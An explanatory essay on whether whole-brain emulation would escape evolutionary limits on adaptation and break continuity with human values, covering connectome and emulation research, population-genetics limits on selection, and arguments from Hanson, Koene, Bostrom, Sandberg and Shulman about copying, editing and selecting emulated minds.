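# Whether whole-brain emulation would bypass evolutionary limits on adaptation and break continuity with human values

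## Whole-brain emulation and the argument about it

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for building a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. A running model of a human brain would be an emulated mind, a person who exists as software, also called an "upload" or "em". Nobody has built one, and researchers have not yet managed to emulate even the tiny nervous system of a worm. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1990s because an emulated mind would have properties that no biological mind has. Anyone with access to it could copy it, store it, restart it from the stored copy, run it faster than a brain runs, and perhaps edit it.

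Some writers infer that emulated minds would escape the limits evolution sets on how fast a species can adapt. Some also claim that the resulting minds would no longer hold human values, meaning the things people care about for their own sake, including moral convictions and lasting preferences. Both claims depend on what an emulation is and how someone might come to have one.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

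The economist Robin Hanson (1994) gave an early statement of the idea in *If Uploads Come First*, which asked what would happen if designing an intelligent machine from scratch proved harder than copying a brain. In his scenario, neuroscientists still don't understand the brain's overall organisation, but they learn how its small units work. These might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. For each kind of unit, they find a rule that predicts its next state from its present state and the signals it receives. They then take one brain apart, record the kind, state and connections of every unit, and use this information to build a computer model. If each rule is good enough, the model should respond to the same inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original brain, even if it gets many small details wrong.

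Similarly, programmers who port old software to a new machine need to know the language the program was written in, but not how it works.

Hanson argues that the rules only need to be good enough, because ordinary physics is finite and local and brain states are stable under small disturbances. Stability matters most to this argument, since without it every tiny error would grow. He allows that the rules may be hard to find, and that a nearly correct model could be miserable. If it got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, for example, it would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

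An engineer who ported a person in this way would have a copy of that person's loyalties and conscience without knowing which of the enormous number of stored quantities encoded them. The engineer could therefore copy the mind easily but would find it hard to edit intelligently. Hanson expects emulated minds to multiply for a long period before anyone understands brains well enough to modify them substantially. His forecast that human values would begin to evolve again depends on little more than the ability to copy minds.

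### What would count as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation matches the outputs of the original, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

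The same goes for values. A record of what someone has said and done covers only the situations that person has faced, and an emulated mind would soon face situations that nobody has faced before. Whether it continued to care about the same things would depend on its underlying mechanisms.

Emulations can vary in fidelity, which is how closely they match the original in behaviour, learning and feeling over time. The field has no agreed way to measure this. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose using tests of function to decide which details a model can leave out.

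Zanichelli and colleagues divide whole-brain emulation into recording, mapping and modelling. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living animal. They then fix the brain chemically and slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick, which destroys it. They image the sections and trace every connection to produce a wiring map, called a connectome. Finally, they build a model on that map, tune it until its activity resembles the recordings, and connect it to a real or virtual body.

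### Worm, fly, mouse and human

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, there are now about ten complete maps from different animals. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that joins a nervous system to a simulated body, includes 136 of the neurons and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl toward a chemical. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. By their scaling trend, extending this to roughly two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. A model built from pooled data also does not copy any individual worm, because as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

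Most of the recent news concerns the fruit fly. In 2024 a consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In the same year Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a running model, using a method that *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes as the minimal one. Every neuron has the same settings. It adds up its inputs, leaks charge, and fires at a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is *c* × *A*ᵢⱼ, where *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses between them (negative if they inhibit) and *c* is a single constant for the whole brain, fitted by trial and error. The model is crude, but it identifies pathways behind feeding and grooming.

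In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected the Shiu model to a virtual fly body, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes touch and taste signals to the brain model and reads the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to a fly's body. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies then produce the walking movements. Learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. A LessWrong essay, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, objected that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, asked the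 field to agree on definitions and criteria for success.

Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues soon illustrated the objection with an experiment. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they attached a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The hybrid walked like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so the realism must have come from the training and the body. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is faithful. It would be even weaker evidence about a mind's values, which are harder to observe.

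On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus and others. It is the largest brain map to date and includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which the Eon model lacked. Within days, hobbyists had the virtual fly playing video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and that in some the added training contributes so much that the connectome is irrelevant. A wiring map gives the number of connections but not their exact strength and delay, or the electrical properties of each cell.

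A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece anyone has densely mapped is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Computing power is less of an obstacle. In November 2025, a team led from Tokyo's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. But no map of a whole mouse cortex exists, so the simulation cannot copy any particular mouse's cortex. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who helped build it, told GeekWire that running such a model does not make it complete or accurate.

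The estimated cost of mapping a mouse connectome is falling quickly. A 2023 estimate allowed up to 17 years, with $7–21 billion for human proofreading alone. A January 2026 essay from Asimov Press, *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates about five years and $100 million, thanks to tissue that swells for easier imaging, protein barcodes that colour each neuron differently, and AI that checks the tracing. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported in March that Eon aims to emulate a mouse within two years. That looks very optimistic if the map alone takes five.

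Researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104 of them. Images of an entire human brain at the necessary resolution would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported on 2 November that Stanford University's new Digital Brain Project will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. That may yield a useful simulation of human brains in general, but it will not be an emulation of any individual. According to the Asimov Press essay, a first human emulation is likely within a few decades.

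The difficulty of recording brain activity may outlast the other obstacles. Microscopes can scan dead tissue slowly, but a living mammalian brain has to be recorded in real time, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect full recordings of one to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human would therefore have to infer from structure how most of the cells behave. Current models are also least detailed on plasticity (the way experience rewires a brain) and on the chemical signals that set mood and motivation. A model missing much of that detail could still pass a short test of behaviour, but it could hardly show how a person's values would hold up over ten years.

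### Koene's case for leaving the balance

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, a co-founder of Carboncopies, gave an evolutionary reason to want emulation. His 2011 abstract *Embracing competitive developments* starts from the premise that competition and natural selection operate everywhere and at every scale. That competition produced human brains, and it favoured the survival of genes. But people care chiefly about their own future experiences and their own ways of learning, remembering and using what they know. Koene calls these the patterns of the mind's functions, and holds that we have more interest in their survival than in that of any sequence of DNA.

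He concludes that people should try to escape an arrangement tuned for gene survival in one planet's biosphere. His goal is a "substrate-independent mind", one that can run on more than one kind of hardware. He counts six technical routes to it and considers whole-brain emulation the most conservative, because it re-implements what the brain already does. Emulation would also open every operation to inspection, so an emulated mind could try gradual, tentative changes to its abilities and even to its reward functions, the mechanisms that make some outcomes feel worth pursuing. This is self-modification in the strong sense, meaning deliberate change to one's own structure or settings beyond ordinary learning.

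Koene warns that a thinking being that can rewrite its rewards may lose any fixed purpose grounded in its drives. He believes this loss can lead to nihilism, and from there to passivity, suicide or defeat by competitors with stronger drives. Human intelligence may therefore be finely balanced to suit its niche, and most modifications would upset that balance. He doubts for the same reason that truly general superintelligent AI is possible. The step from editable rewards to nihilism is the weakest part of this argument, since plenty of people revise their aims in adulthood and carry on well. The point about balance does not depend on that step, because a complicated system that works is easier to damage than to improve.

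The plan is to leave the balance in small steps, keeping those that sustain "survival-oriented behavior". Because this tests only for survival, a mind could pass at every step and still end up caring about none of the things it cared about at the start.

### The argument in five premises

Koene hopes for much of what others fear, and the fear uses several of the same steps. Set out in order, they are:

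1. Evolution adapts minds slowly and blindly. It needs many generations, and it has no foresight.
2. Emulated minds could be edited, by themselves or by whoever controls the hardware.
3. Editing or selection would therefore change emulated minds fast. Selection here is any change in a population that comes about because some variants multiply more than others, whether or not anyone intends it.
4. Human values depend on the evolved brain.
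5. Fast change would therefore break continuity of values, the connection between what a mind cared about earlier and what it cares about later.

The inferences are looser than the numbering makes them look. Even if people could edit emulated minds, they might not do so, and the edits might not work. If Koene is right about the balance, most would fail. Premise 3 also combines editing with foresight, which might count as bypassing evolution, with selection among copies, which is evolution on new hardware. Premise 4 can hold to different degrees, depending largely on whether values need the brain's fine detail or only its broad design. The last step needs more than speed, because a religious convert may change in a week and still regard the new convictions as a fulfillment of the old ones.

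People reach three different conclusions depending on which of these premises they accept. The first is that emulation would break continuity with human values, and that emulated minds would soon hold values no present human would recognise or endorse. The second is that emulation would preserve values better than human life does now, because a copy starts with all of its original's values while a child picks up only some of its parents'. The third is that emulation would speed up evolution rather than escape it, since minds that copied themselves more readily would come to outnumber the rest. Hanson accepts the premise of the second view but reaches the third conclusion, because he argues that when copying transmits values so reliably, other influences would weaken the effects of selection less.

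## The limits evolution sets on adaptation

Premise 1, that evolution adapts minds slowly and blindly, conflates limits on speed, reach and target. Evolution is slow, it cannot reach some designs however many generations it has, and it favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not anybody would want the result. A technology might remove one of these limits without removing the other two.

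### How fast a trait can move

Breeders of plants and animals use a short formula, the breeder's equation, to predict how much a trait will change in one generation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

The selection differential, *S*, is the difference between the average of the parents (counting each parent once for every child) and the average of the population they came from. The response, *R*, is how far the next generation's average moves. The heritability, *h*², is the fraction of *S* that passes to the children. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* defines it as the share of a trait's variance associated with additive genetic variation, meaning genetic differences whose effects add up. It is usually well below one because the environment also affects traits. For example, tall parents are tall partly because they ate well when young, and their children do not inherit the effect of that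 diet.

If a mental trait has a heritability of 0.4 and parents score on average 0.1 standard deviations above the population mean, the average rises by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, a rise of one standard deviation takes 25 generations, or about 700 years if a generation lasts 28 years. The average person would then score above roughly 84 per cent of the original population. That is a large change in a period that is short by the standards of the fossil record, but it requires selection to keep the same strength and direction for about as long as has passed since the Black Death.

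Adaptation tends to be slower in measured cases. In one red deer population, females that calved earlier left more offspring over their lives. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* reports a heritability of 0.17 for calving date and a selection differential of 1.37 days. With these values, the breeder's equation predicts a shift of about a quarter of a day per generation, or about a day and a half over the 45 years of the study.

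For humans, the best evidence comes from DNA in old bones. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* draws on the genomes of 15,836 people and finds that selection has strongly affected many hundreds of gene variants in the last ten thousand years. Combinations of variants that now predict traits such as body fat have shifted by about one standard deviation. If that shift took the whole period, it took about 360 generations, compared with 25 in the worked example. Researchers calibrated these predictions in industrial societies, so it is unclear how the same variants affected early farmers. The number of affected genes is also unsettled. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) used different methods to test 7,244 people from five world regions and found 31 signals of selection that passed a genome-wide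 threshold.

A beneficial new gene can take hundreds of thousands of years to spread. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, consider a mutation that starts in 0.01 per cent of a population. If it raises its carriers' fitness (roughly, their expected number of surviving offspring) by 0.1 per cent, it takes 9,200 generations to reach half the population, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. An advantage of 10 per cent would cut this to 92 generations, but selection is fairly weak for most traits in most species.

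### The cost of natural selection

Selecting for many traits at once is harder than selecting for one. "The Cost of Natural Selection", a 1957 article in the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990), is the classic attempt to estimate how much harder. It begins with a problem in cattle breeding. Perhaps one cow in a hundred combines all the qualities a breeder wants, but the breeder cannot cull even half the females without running short of calves. Wild species face the same constraint. On soot-blackened trees, birds could halve the number of pale peppered moths in a day. Had selection been that severe on ten independent traits, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived, and the species would presumably have died out.

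Haldane therefore counted "selective deaths", the ones that would not have happened if every individual had carried the favoured gene. Missed births count as well. In the simplest case, where each individual carries one copy of the gene, the total number of selective deaths is about *D* times the number of individuals in a generation, with

*D* = −ln *p*₀

where *p*₀ is the favoured gene's starting frequency. For a gene that starts at 1 in 10,000, *D* is 9.2. The strength of selection drops out, unless it is extreme, because strong selection causes more deaths per generation but needs fewer generations. In species with two copies of each gene the total is usually higher, and Haldane took 30 as a representative value.

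A species that replaces one gene every *n* generations loses about 30/*n* of its reproductive capacity to selection. Haldane thought a loss of 10 per cent was realistic over the long run, which gives one replacement every 300 generations. For humans, 300 generations is more than 8,000 years. Two species that differ at a thousand genes would need at least 300,000 generations to diverge.

Haldane ends the article by warning that "my conclusions will probably need drastic revision", and revisions soon followed. As Kimura and Crow report in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, the mathematician William Feller argued that Haldane had neglected changes in population size and that the true cost of selection could be much lower. A more damaging reply concerned Haldane's standard of comparison. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) explains that he measured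 the average individual against an ideal one carrying every favourable gene then spreading, although no individual has them all when many are spreading at once. Warren Ewens instead compared the average with the best individual likely to exist, which cut the estimated wait between replacements from 300 generations to about 20. John Maynard Smith pointed out that one death can count towards many replacements if individuals who lack several favourable genes are especially likely to die. However, his model avoids much of the problem by assuming that the survivors can always produce enough young to refill the population.

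Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein rederived the limit without the ideal individual, using the number of offspring a population can spare. If each adult has *k* offspring left for selection to act on after accidental deaths, replacements must be at least −ln *p*₀ / ln *k* generations apart. Haldane's 10 per cent corresponds to *k* = 1.1, which gives a minimum of 97 generations. If *k* were 2, the minimum would be 13 generations.

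The speed limit therefore depends heavily on the share of deaths that are selective. Haldane based his figure of 10 per cent on scanty evidence, and later writers mostly copied it. Matheson and colleagues checked it against records of 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, grown under eight combinations of site, water and crowding. The share ranged from 8.5 to 95 per cent. They also show that no general formula for the speed limit exists once selection acts at more than one stage of life. Thale cress in an experiment is a poor guide to humans, because women rarely bear more than 20 children, and the human limit may well be tighter.

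*Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (Weissman and Barton, 2012) derives a different limit on the rate of adaptation. Favourable mutations usually arise in different individuals and compete until sexual reproduction brings them together. In the paper's model, this competition limits adaptation to about one replacement per 200 generations in each centimorgan, a unit of distance along a chromosome. The human genome is roughly 3,500 centimorgans long, so this limit allows much faster adaptation than Haldane's.

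Haldane's cost of selection holds up as a principle, but his estimate of its size does not. P. J. Darlington thought Haldane had overstated the cost, but still judged it so heavy that complex organisms never finish adapting and most species are "just a little better than their competitors for the time being". But the cost applies only to changes that spread through births and deaths, not to changes people make by learning a skill or taking a medicine.

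### Designs evolution cannot reach

More time would not remove every obstacle. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest a question to put to any proposed improvement of human beings: if it is such a good idea, why have we not evolved it already? They accept three kinds of answer:

- **Evolutionary restrictions.** The trait would have helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but evolution could not produce it, or has not had time.
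- **Changed trade-offs.** Evolution struck a balance that suited hunter-gatherers on the African savannah and does not suit people now.
- **Value discordance.** People want the trait, but it does not help them leave descendants.

If none of these applies, they expect the improvement to fail or to have a hidden drawback. This is a more specific version of Koene's worry that most changes to a finely balanced mind would damage it, because it gives some idea of which changes might be harmless.

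Evolution can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that any small change would make worse even though some large change would make it better. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the appendix. It does little for us and can kill when it becomes infected, so our ancestors would probably have been better off without one. But a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily. Evolution would have to pass through the small, dangerous sizes to get rid of it, and at each step people with slightly larger ones would do better. A surgeon can just take it out. More generally, as Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) note in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, an engineer can start from the desired result, work back to the full set of changes it requires, and make them all at once, so the intermediate stages never have to survive on their own.

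The way genes are inherited can prevent evolution from producing a good design throughout a population. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a dangerous anaemia. Where malaria is common, everyone would ideally have exactly one copy. But when two people with one copy have a child, the child has a one in four chance of inheriting two. Natural selection cannot change those odds, although genetic screening could.

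Evolution also has to build on what is already there. Walking upright constrained the human birth canal, which limited the size of a newborn's head and so the growth of the brain before birth. Hanson observes that the brain evolved largely by leaving old, complex systems alone and wrapping new modules around them.

Living tissue also cannot make some things at all. Proteins work in water and exert fairly weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about 20 times the energy that a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel. Evolution therefore could not produce diamond tooth enamel, even though it might have been useful. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals but cannot join them into a titanium skeleton. Bostrom and Sandberg think it equally unlikely that evolution could have added fast silicon chips to the brain.

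Emulation would remove some of these obstacles but not others. An emulated brain would not have to fit through a birth canal or run on the chemistry of cells. But a faithful emulation would reproduce the brain's layout, with the older systems still inside the newer ones, and it would start at the same local optimum as the original brain.

Enhancement is easier where the trade-offs that shaped human evolution have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. When food was scarce, the disadvantage of a brain that used more energy outweighed the benefit. Today many people would happily eat more to have more mental energy. Drugs that keep people awake are a more doubtful case, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions. If one of those functions explains why we sleep as much as we do, sleeping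 less could do harm that eating more wouldn't offset.

### Reproduction and what people value

Even if evolution were fast and could build anything, it would still favour traits for their effect on reproduction. Many traits that help people reproduce are also ones they want, such as health and good eyesight. Musical talent may once have helped to attract mates. But people also want to control their fertility, and no ancestor gained descendants from being able to switch it off at will, which helps explain why people had to invent contraception.

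People adapt quickly to good fortune and start wanting more, a tendency psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Jealousy, anxiety and envy of other people's status may have helped our ancestors compete, but they still make people miserable. Compassion can benefit others while reducing an individual's reproductive success. An unusually compassionate hunter-gatherer might have spared enemies who later came back, or given away more than was ever repaid, but the band as a whole could still have been better off.

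Bostrom and Sandberg accept this kind of answer only if we can say how the change would reduce fitness. If a change has value to us but evolution has not made it, it probably reduces fitness somehow. Having fewer children might be an acceptable drawback, but an unknown drawback could be a serious illness. Someone who proposes to make people better at mathematics without knowing why evolution did not has reason to worry.

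Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) uses the term "evolutionary disequilibrium" for the wide gap that has grown between human aims and fitness. Our inherited dispositions do not maximise reproduction in the world we now live in. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm to every bank that would take it, and a woman would donate eggs, but hardly anyone does this. Couples in rich countries often choose to have far fewer children than they could support, even where welfare programmes would ensure the survival of any children they could not support themselves.

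Some groups come closer to the maximum. Bostrom cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect opposed to birth control, whose women had nine children on average. Other research he cites found that Roman Catholic women had about 20 per cent more reproductive success than women of other religions, and that university-educated women had 35 per cent less than women with under seven years of schooling. These figures are old, and differences between religions need not be genetic, but they do show that convictions and education can greatly affect how many descendants people leave.

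Bostrom expects that humans would evolve to fit today's technology and society if both stopped changing. People might come to want offspring for their own sake, rather than wanting sex and the company of children, or they might develop an instinctive aversion to birth control. Hanson likewise regards modern Europe's low birth rates as a temporary aberration and adds that the world is changing too fast for evolution to catch up.

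People can go on caring about things that do not increase their fertility partly because evolution is slow. If selection sped up but still favored fertility, they would have less time to enjoy the mismatch between their values and reproductive success.

### Adaptation without genetic change

Premise 1 is much weaker as a claim about humans than as a claim about genes, because humans already adapt by other means. Milk is an example of both kinds of adaptation. Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after weaning. Dairy farming has favoured people who keep it, and after 5,000 to 10,000 years of selection about 35 per cent of the world's adults do. Some herding peoples without the gene fermented the milk or made cheese instead, and adults today can take a lactase pill with a meal.

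Reading is an even clearer case, because writing is only about 5,500 years old and most people could not read until recently, which left little opportunity for a genetic adaptation to literacy. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* tested whether variants linked to dyslexia had become more or less common over the past 15,000 years and found no overall evidence of selection. This does not rule out a weak effect, but mass literacy evidently did not require a genetic adaptation, since schools taught children to read with brains that had evolved for other purposes. Similarly, caesarean sections have loosened the constraint on the size of a baby's head without any change to the pelvis.

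Culture thus removes much of the limit on how fast people can adapt. An invention can spread within a lifetime, and to people who aren't the inventor's descendants, without Haldane's cost of selection. Part of the limit remains because children don't inherit learning, so each generation has to spend years acquiring what the last one knew. Culture can also change conditions faster than bodies adapt, which is how a taste for sugar that once kept people alive became a cause of diabetes.

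Culture gives people some freedom from selection for reproduction, but that freedom may not last. People can adopt aims that have nothing to do with reproduction, and contraception lets them act on those aims. But a culture that encourages large families may outgrow one that does not, as the Hutterites did. Bostrom thinks cultural evolution could produce a dominant set of ideas hostile to birth control before biological evolution produced an instinct against it. Hanson points out more generally that people's willingness to adopt values from outside the family can vary with inheritance or upbringing. If those who resist outside values have more children, the resistance will tend to spread.

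Of evolution's limits, culture has changed the limit on reach the least, at least for the brain. Tools let people use things that tissue cannot build, such as computer chips, without making them part of the body. Education teaches the brain new skills, and drugs such as methylphenidate can sharpen attention for a few hours. None of these has replaced the brain's inherited plan. A child born today has to learn calculus with much the same kind of brain that hunter-gatherers used to track animals.

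## Whether an emulated mind could redesign itself

An emulated mind would be a very large file of numbers, and anyone with write access could change any of them. Premise 2 is therefore nearly trivial if it means only that people could alter emulated minds. Premise 3 is a much stronger claim, because it requires that the altered mind still work and that improvements accumulate quickly.

### From copying to redesign

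The changes an editor could make to an emulated mind depend mostly on how well the editor understands it. Copying requires no such understanding, and it can raise performance without changing the mind's design. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that people work far better at some times than at others, depending on tiredness, distraction and boredom. An employer could save an emulated mind's state at regular intervals, find the state in which it worked best, and start a fresh copy from that state for each short job. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

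Changing an emulation's speed requires understanding the computer rather than the mind. All the parts speed up in the same proportion, so they stay in step, although the outside world seems to slow down. The speed is limited because a detailed brain model advances in steps of about 0.1 milliseconds, and every chip has to finish its share of a step and pass on the results before the next one begins. That allows 100 microseconds per step at human speed, 20 at five times human speed, and one at a hundred times, which is about as long as a single message takes to cross the network. With present hardware, five times human speed looks feasible and ten times looks doubtful. Actual simulations are far slower. In 2024, one with 86 billion simplified neurons ran on 14,000 graphics chips at about 1/120 of real time.

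Shulman also suggests altering the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. The editor would need to know where a treatment acts, but not why it helps. For instance, to imitate an antidepressant that slows the removal of serotonin, the editor would lower the removal rate wherever the model includes that process. Many such treatments already exist, with records of their side effects. An editor could also make changes that no pill can, such as altering a receptor in only one brain region or for exactly ten minutes.

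Replacing a module, say to give a mind a larger working memory, takes much more knowledge than imitating a drug. The editor has to know which signals cross the module's border and what the rest of the brain does with them. Redesigning everything would take a theory of how brains produce thought, which nobody has. Hanson forecasts that emulated minds would multiply long before anyone could substantially modify them. This is plausible for new modules and complete redesigns but less plausible for imitated drugs, and trial and error might produce substantial changes without the missing knowledge.

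### Searching without understanding

Shulman describes a way to improve a mind without knowing how it works:

1. Save the state of an emulated mind.
2. Start thousands or millions of copies from it, and give each one a different course of teaching or a different alteration to its software.
3. Test them all.
4. Use the best performers to build the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.
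5. Repeat.

He expects most of the software alterations to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill. The search can still succeed if a few alterations help, because deleting the failed copies frees computers for the next attempt. Some discoveries would work only in the mind they were tested on, while others would also work in unrelated minds.

This is selection guided by a good deal of foresight. The experimenter decides what to vary and what counts as success, and can keep a variant that performs poorly if it looks like a step towards something better. Natural selection can't do that, which is one reason species get stuck at local optima. Purely random edits escape them less easily, because many large random changes made together will nearly always break something.

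The breeder's equation, *R* = *h*² × *S*, gives a rough estimate of the speed. An animal passes on only the heritable part of its advantage, but a copy receives everything, including edits, learned skills and even a good mood, so the fraction passed on (*h*²) rises to about 1. The selection differential (*S*) also grows, because a single winner can supply the entire next round. If test scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 copies will on average score 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. With *h*² at 1, the response (*R*) is also 3.24 standard deviations per round, compared with 0.04 per generation in the human example above.

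The comparison flatters the search, partly because copies of one mind probably differ from each other much less than people do, so each standard deviation is worth less. The winner of a contest among a thousand will also have been lucky, and luck does not copy. Suppose that a share *r* of the variance in scores reflects lasting differences between the copies, and that the average edit lowers performance by *m* standard deviations. The expected change from the original template is then

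*R* = 3.24 × *r* − *m*

With a perfect test and edits that are harmless on average, this gives 3.24 again. With *r* = 0.5 and *m* = 2, it gives 1.62 − 2 = −0.38, so the winner is on average worse than the mind it replaces. A careful experimenter would retest the winner against the template before adopting it. Making the test more reliable usually helps more than adding copies, because going from a thousand copies to a million only raises the 3.24 to 4.86.

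If the blind search produced a mind somewhat better at neuroscience than any human, that mind might work out how brains function and start choosing edits based on that understanding. Longer rounds would give it more time to do so before the next set of random changes. This is the most direct route from copying a mind to one that redesigns itself, but it requires the blind search to produce such a mind first.

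Park (2026) has already run a small version of such a search on a simulated fly, described in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*. Park compressed the fly's brain into 512 groups of neurons, plus 1,000 of the Kenyon cells that encode odours. Populations of 512 simulated foragers then evolved for 600 generations, with thousands of small random changes to the connections of every child. In one early experiment, a fairly large minority of single-step mutants outperformed unaltered copies of their parent, 9.6 per cent at the start and 7.0 per cent after 500 generations.

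The search also missed a valuable shortcut. In the fly, signals from the smell receptors typically cross three connections before they reach the neurons that command movement. Park rewired the starting brain so that about a tenth of the receptors' output went straight to those neurons. In all ten pairs of runs, populations that evolved from the rewired brain finished ahead of those that evolved from the unaltered brain, typically by 0.44 over a score of about 2.4. Random mutation could have built the same shortcut, since it added a few new connections to every child, but the unaltered populations had not caught up by the last test.

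The rewiring gave no detectable advantage at generation 0. It helped only after the rest of the brain had evolved to use it, so a search that kept only changes with immediate benefits could easily have discarded it. Park's foragers live in a flat square and have heavily simplified brains, so the percentages will not carry over to people, but the difficulty with delayed benefits probably will.

### What a round of testing would cost

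A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. If a model stores 16 bytes for each one, they take up 2.7 million gigabytes. An H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI data centres, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the synapses alone would take about 34,000 chips. The extra variables needed for learning would roughly double the storage, while storing numbers at lower precision and removing very weak synapses would reduce it. A reasonable central guess is 20,000 chips per emulated mind, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour.

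Running one copy for 30 days at human speed then costs $28.8 million (720 hours at $40,000 an hour), and a round with 1,000 copies costs $28.8 billion. The round would also occupy 20 million chips at once, which is half the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 if the total is about 40 million H100-equivalents.

Some of the assumptions make an enormous difference:

| Change to the assumptions | Cost per round | Calendar time |
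|---|---|---|
| None | $28.8 billion | 30 days |
| Every copy runs at five times human speed | $5.8 billion | 6 days |
| 900 copies fail and stop after the first day | $3.7 billion | 30 days |
| Computing is ten times cheaper | $2.9 billion | 30 days |
| Computing is a thousand times cheaper | $29 million | 30 days |

Running a mind faster saves money because the number of chips depends on memory rather than arithmetic, so the same 20,000 chips can provide five days of experience for the price of one. Stopping obvious failures early saves even more. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would fall a thousandfold in 20 years, and many companies could then afford a round every month.

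Simpler brain models might lower the price sooner. But a simplification that behaves correctly for a few seconds may go wrong over months, which is the timescale the test is meant to examine.

The experimenters would also have to recover their costs. Shulman observes that if an improved mind copied itself as much as it could, it would quickly drive wages down to subsistence, leaving little profit from the improvement. Whoever paid for the search would need a way to prevent unlicensed copies, or a lineage of minds willing not to copy themselves.

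However cheap computing becomes, testing whether an emulated mind keeps learning well for a month requires running it for a month of its own experience. More chips allow more variants to run side by side, and faster chips shorten the calendar time, but each copy still has to live through the month. Any emulated supervisors running at the same speed also experience a full month, which gives them a fair chance to monitor the copies. A hundred consecutive month-long rounds would take a little over eight years at human speed, or about 20 months at five times human speed.

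This is very fast compared with evolution, since a human generation is over 300 times longer than a one-month round. The danger is defects that develop slowly. Monthly tests would miss a disorder that takes five years to develop. It would appear about sixty rounds after the edit that caused it, when the experimenter had already built all the later edits on top of that one.

### Opaque brains and fragile ones

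Critics of the idea first object that an emulated mind would be hard to understand. An editor who cannot tell what any part of the emulation does would not know where to make changes, and a blind search would waste most of its effort on parts that don't matter.

Building a human emulation would remove much of this ignorance, which weakens the objection. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, argues that the main barrier to better models is a shortage of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Nobody has yet recorded a complete brain of any species at the level of single cells. Anyone who had enough data to emulate a person would already know a lot about how human neurons behave. The emulation would then provide recordings of every modelled cell at every moment. An experimenter could also replay the same moment with one cell switched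 off, which is impossible in a living brain. Complete recordings still wouldn't explain how the brain works, and it would be much easier to find the cells behind a particular movement than those behind good judgement.

A second objection is that most changes do harm. Yudkowsky (1996) made an early version of this argument in *Algernon's Law*, based on the observation that the human brain is at a local optimum and also in evolutionary flux. The flux leaves a little room for improvement, and the changed trade-offs that Bostrom and Sandberg describe leave more.

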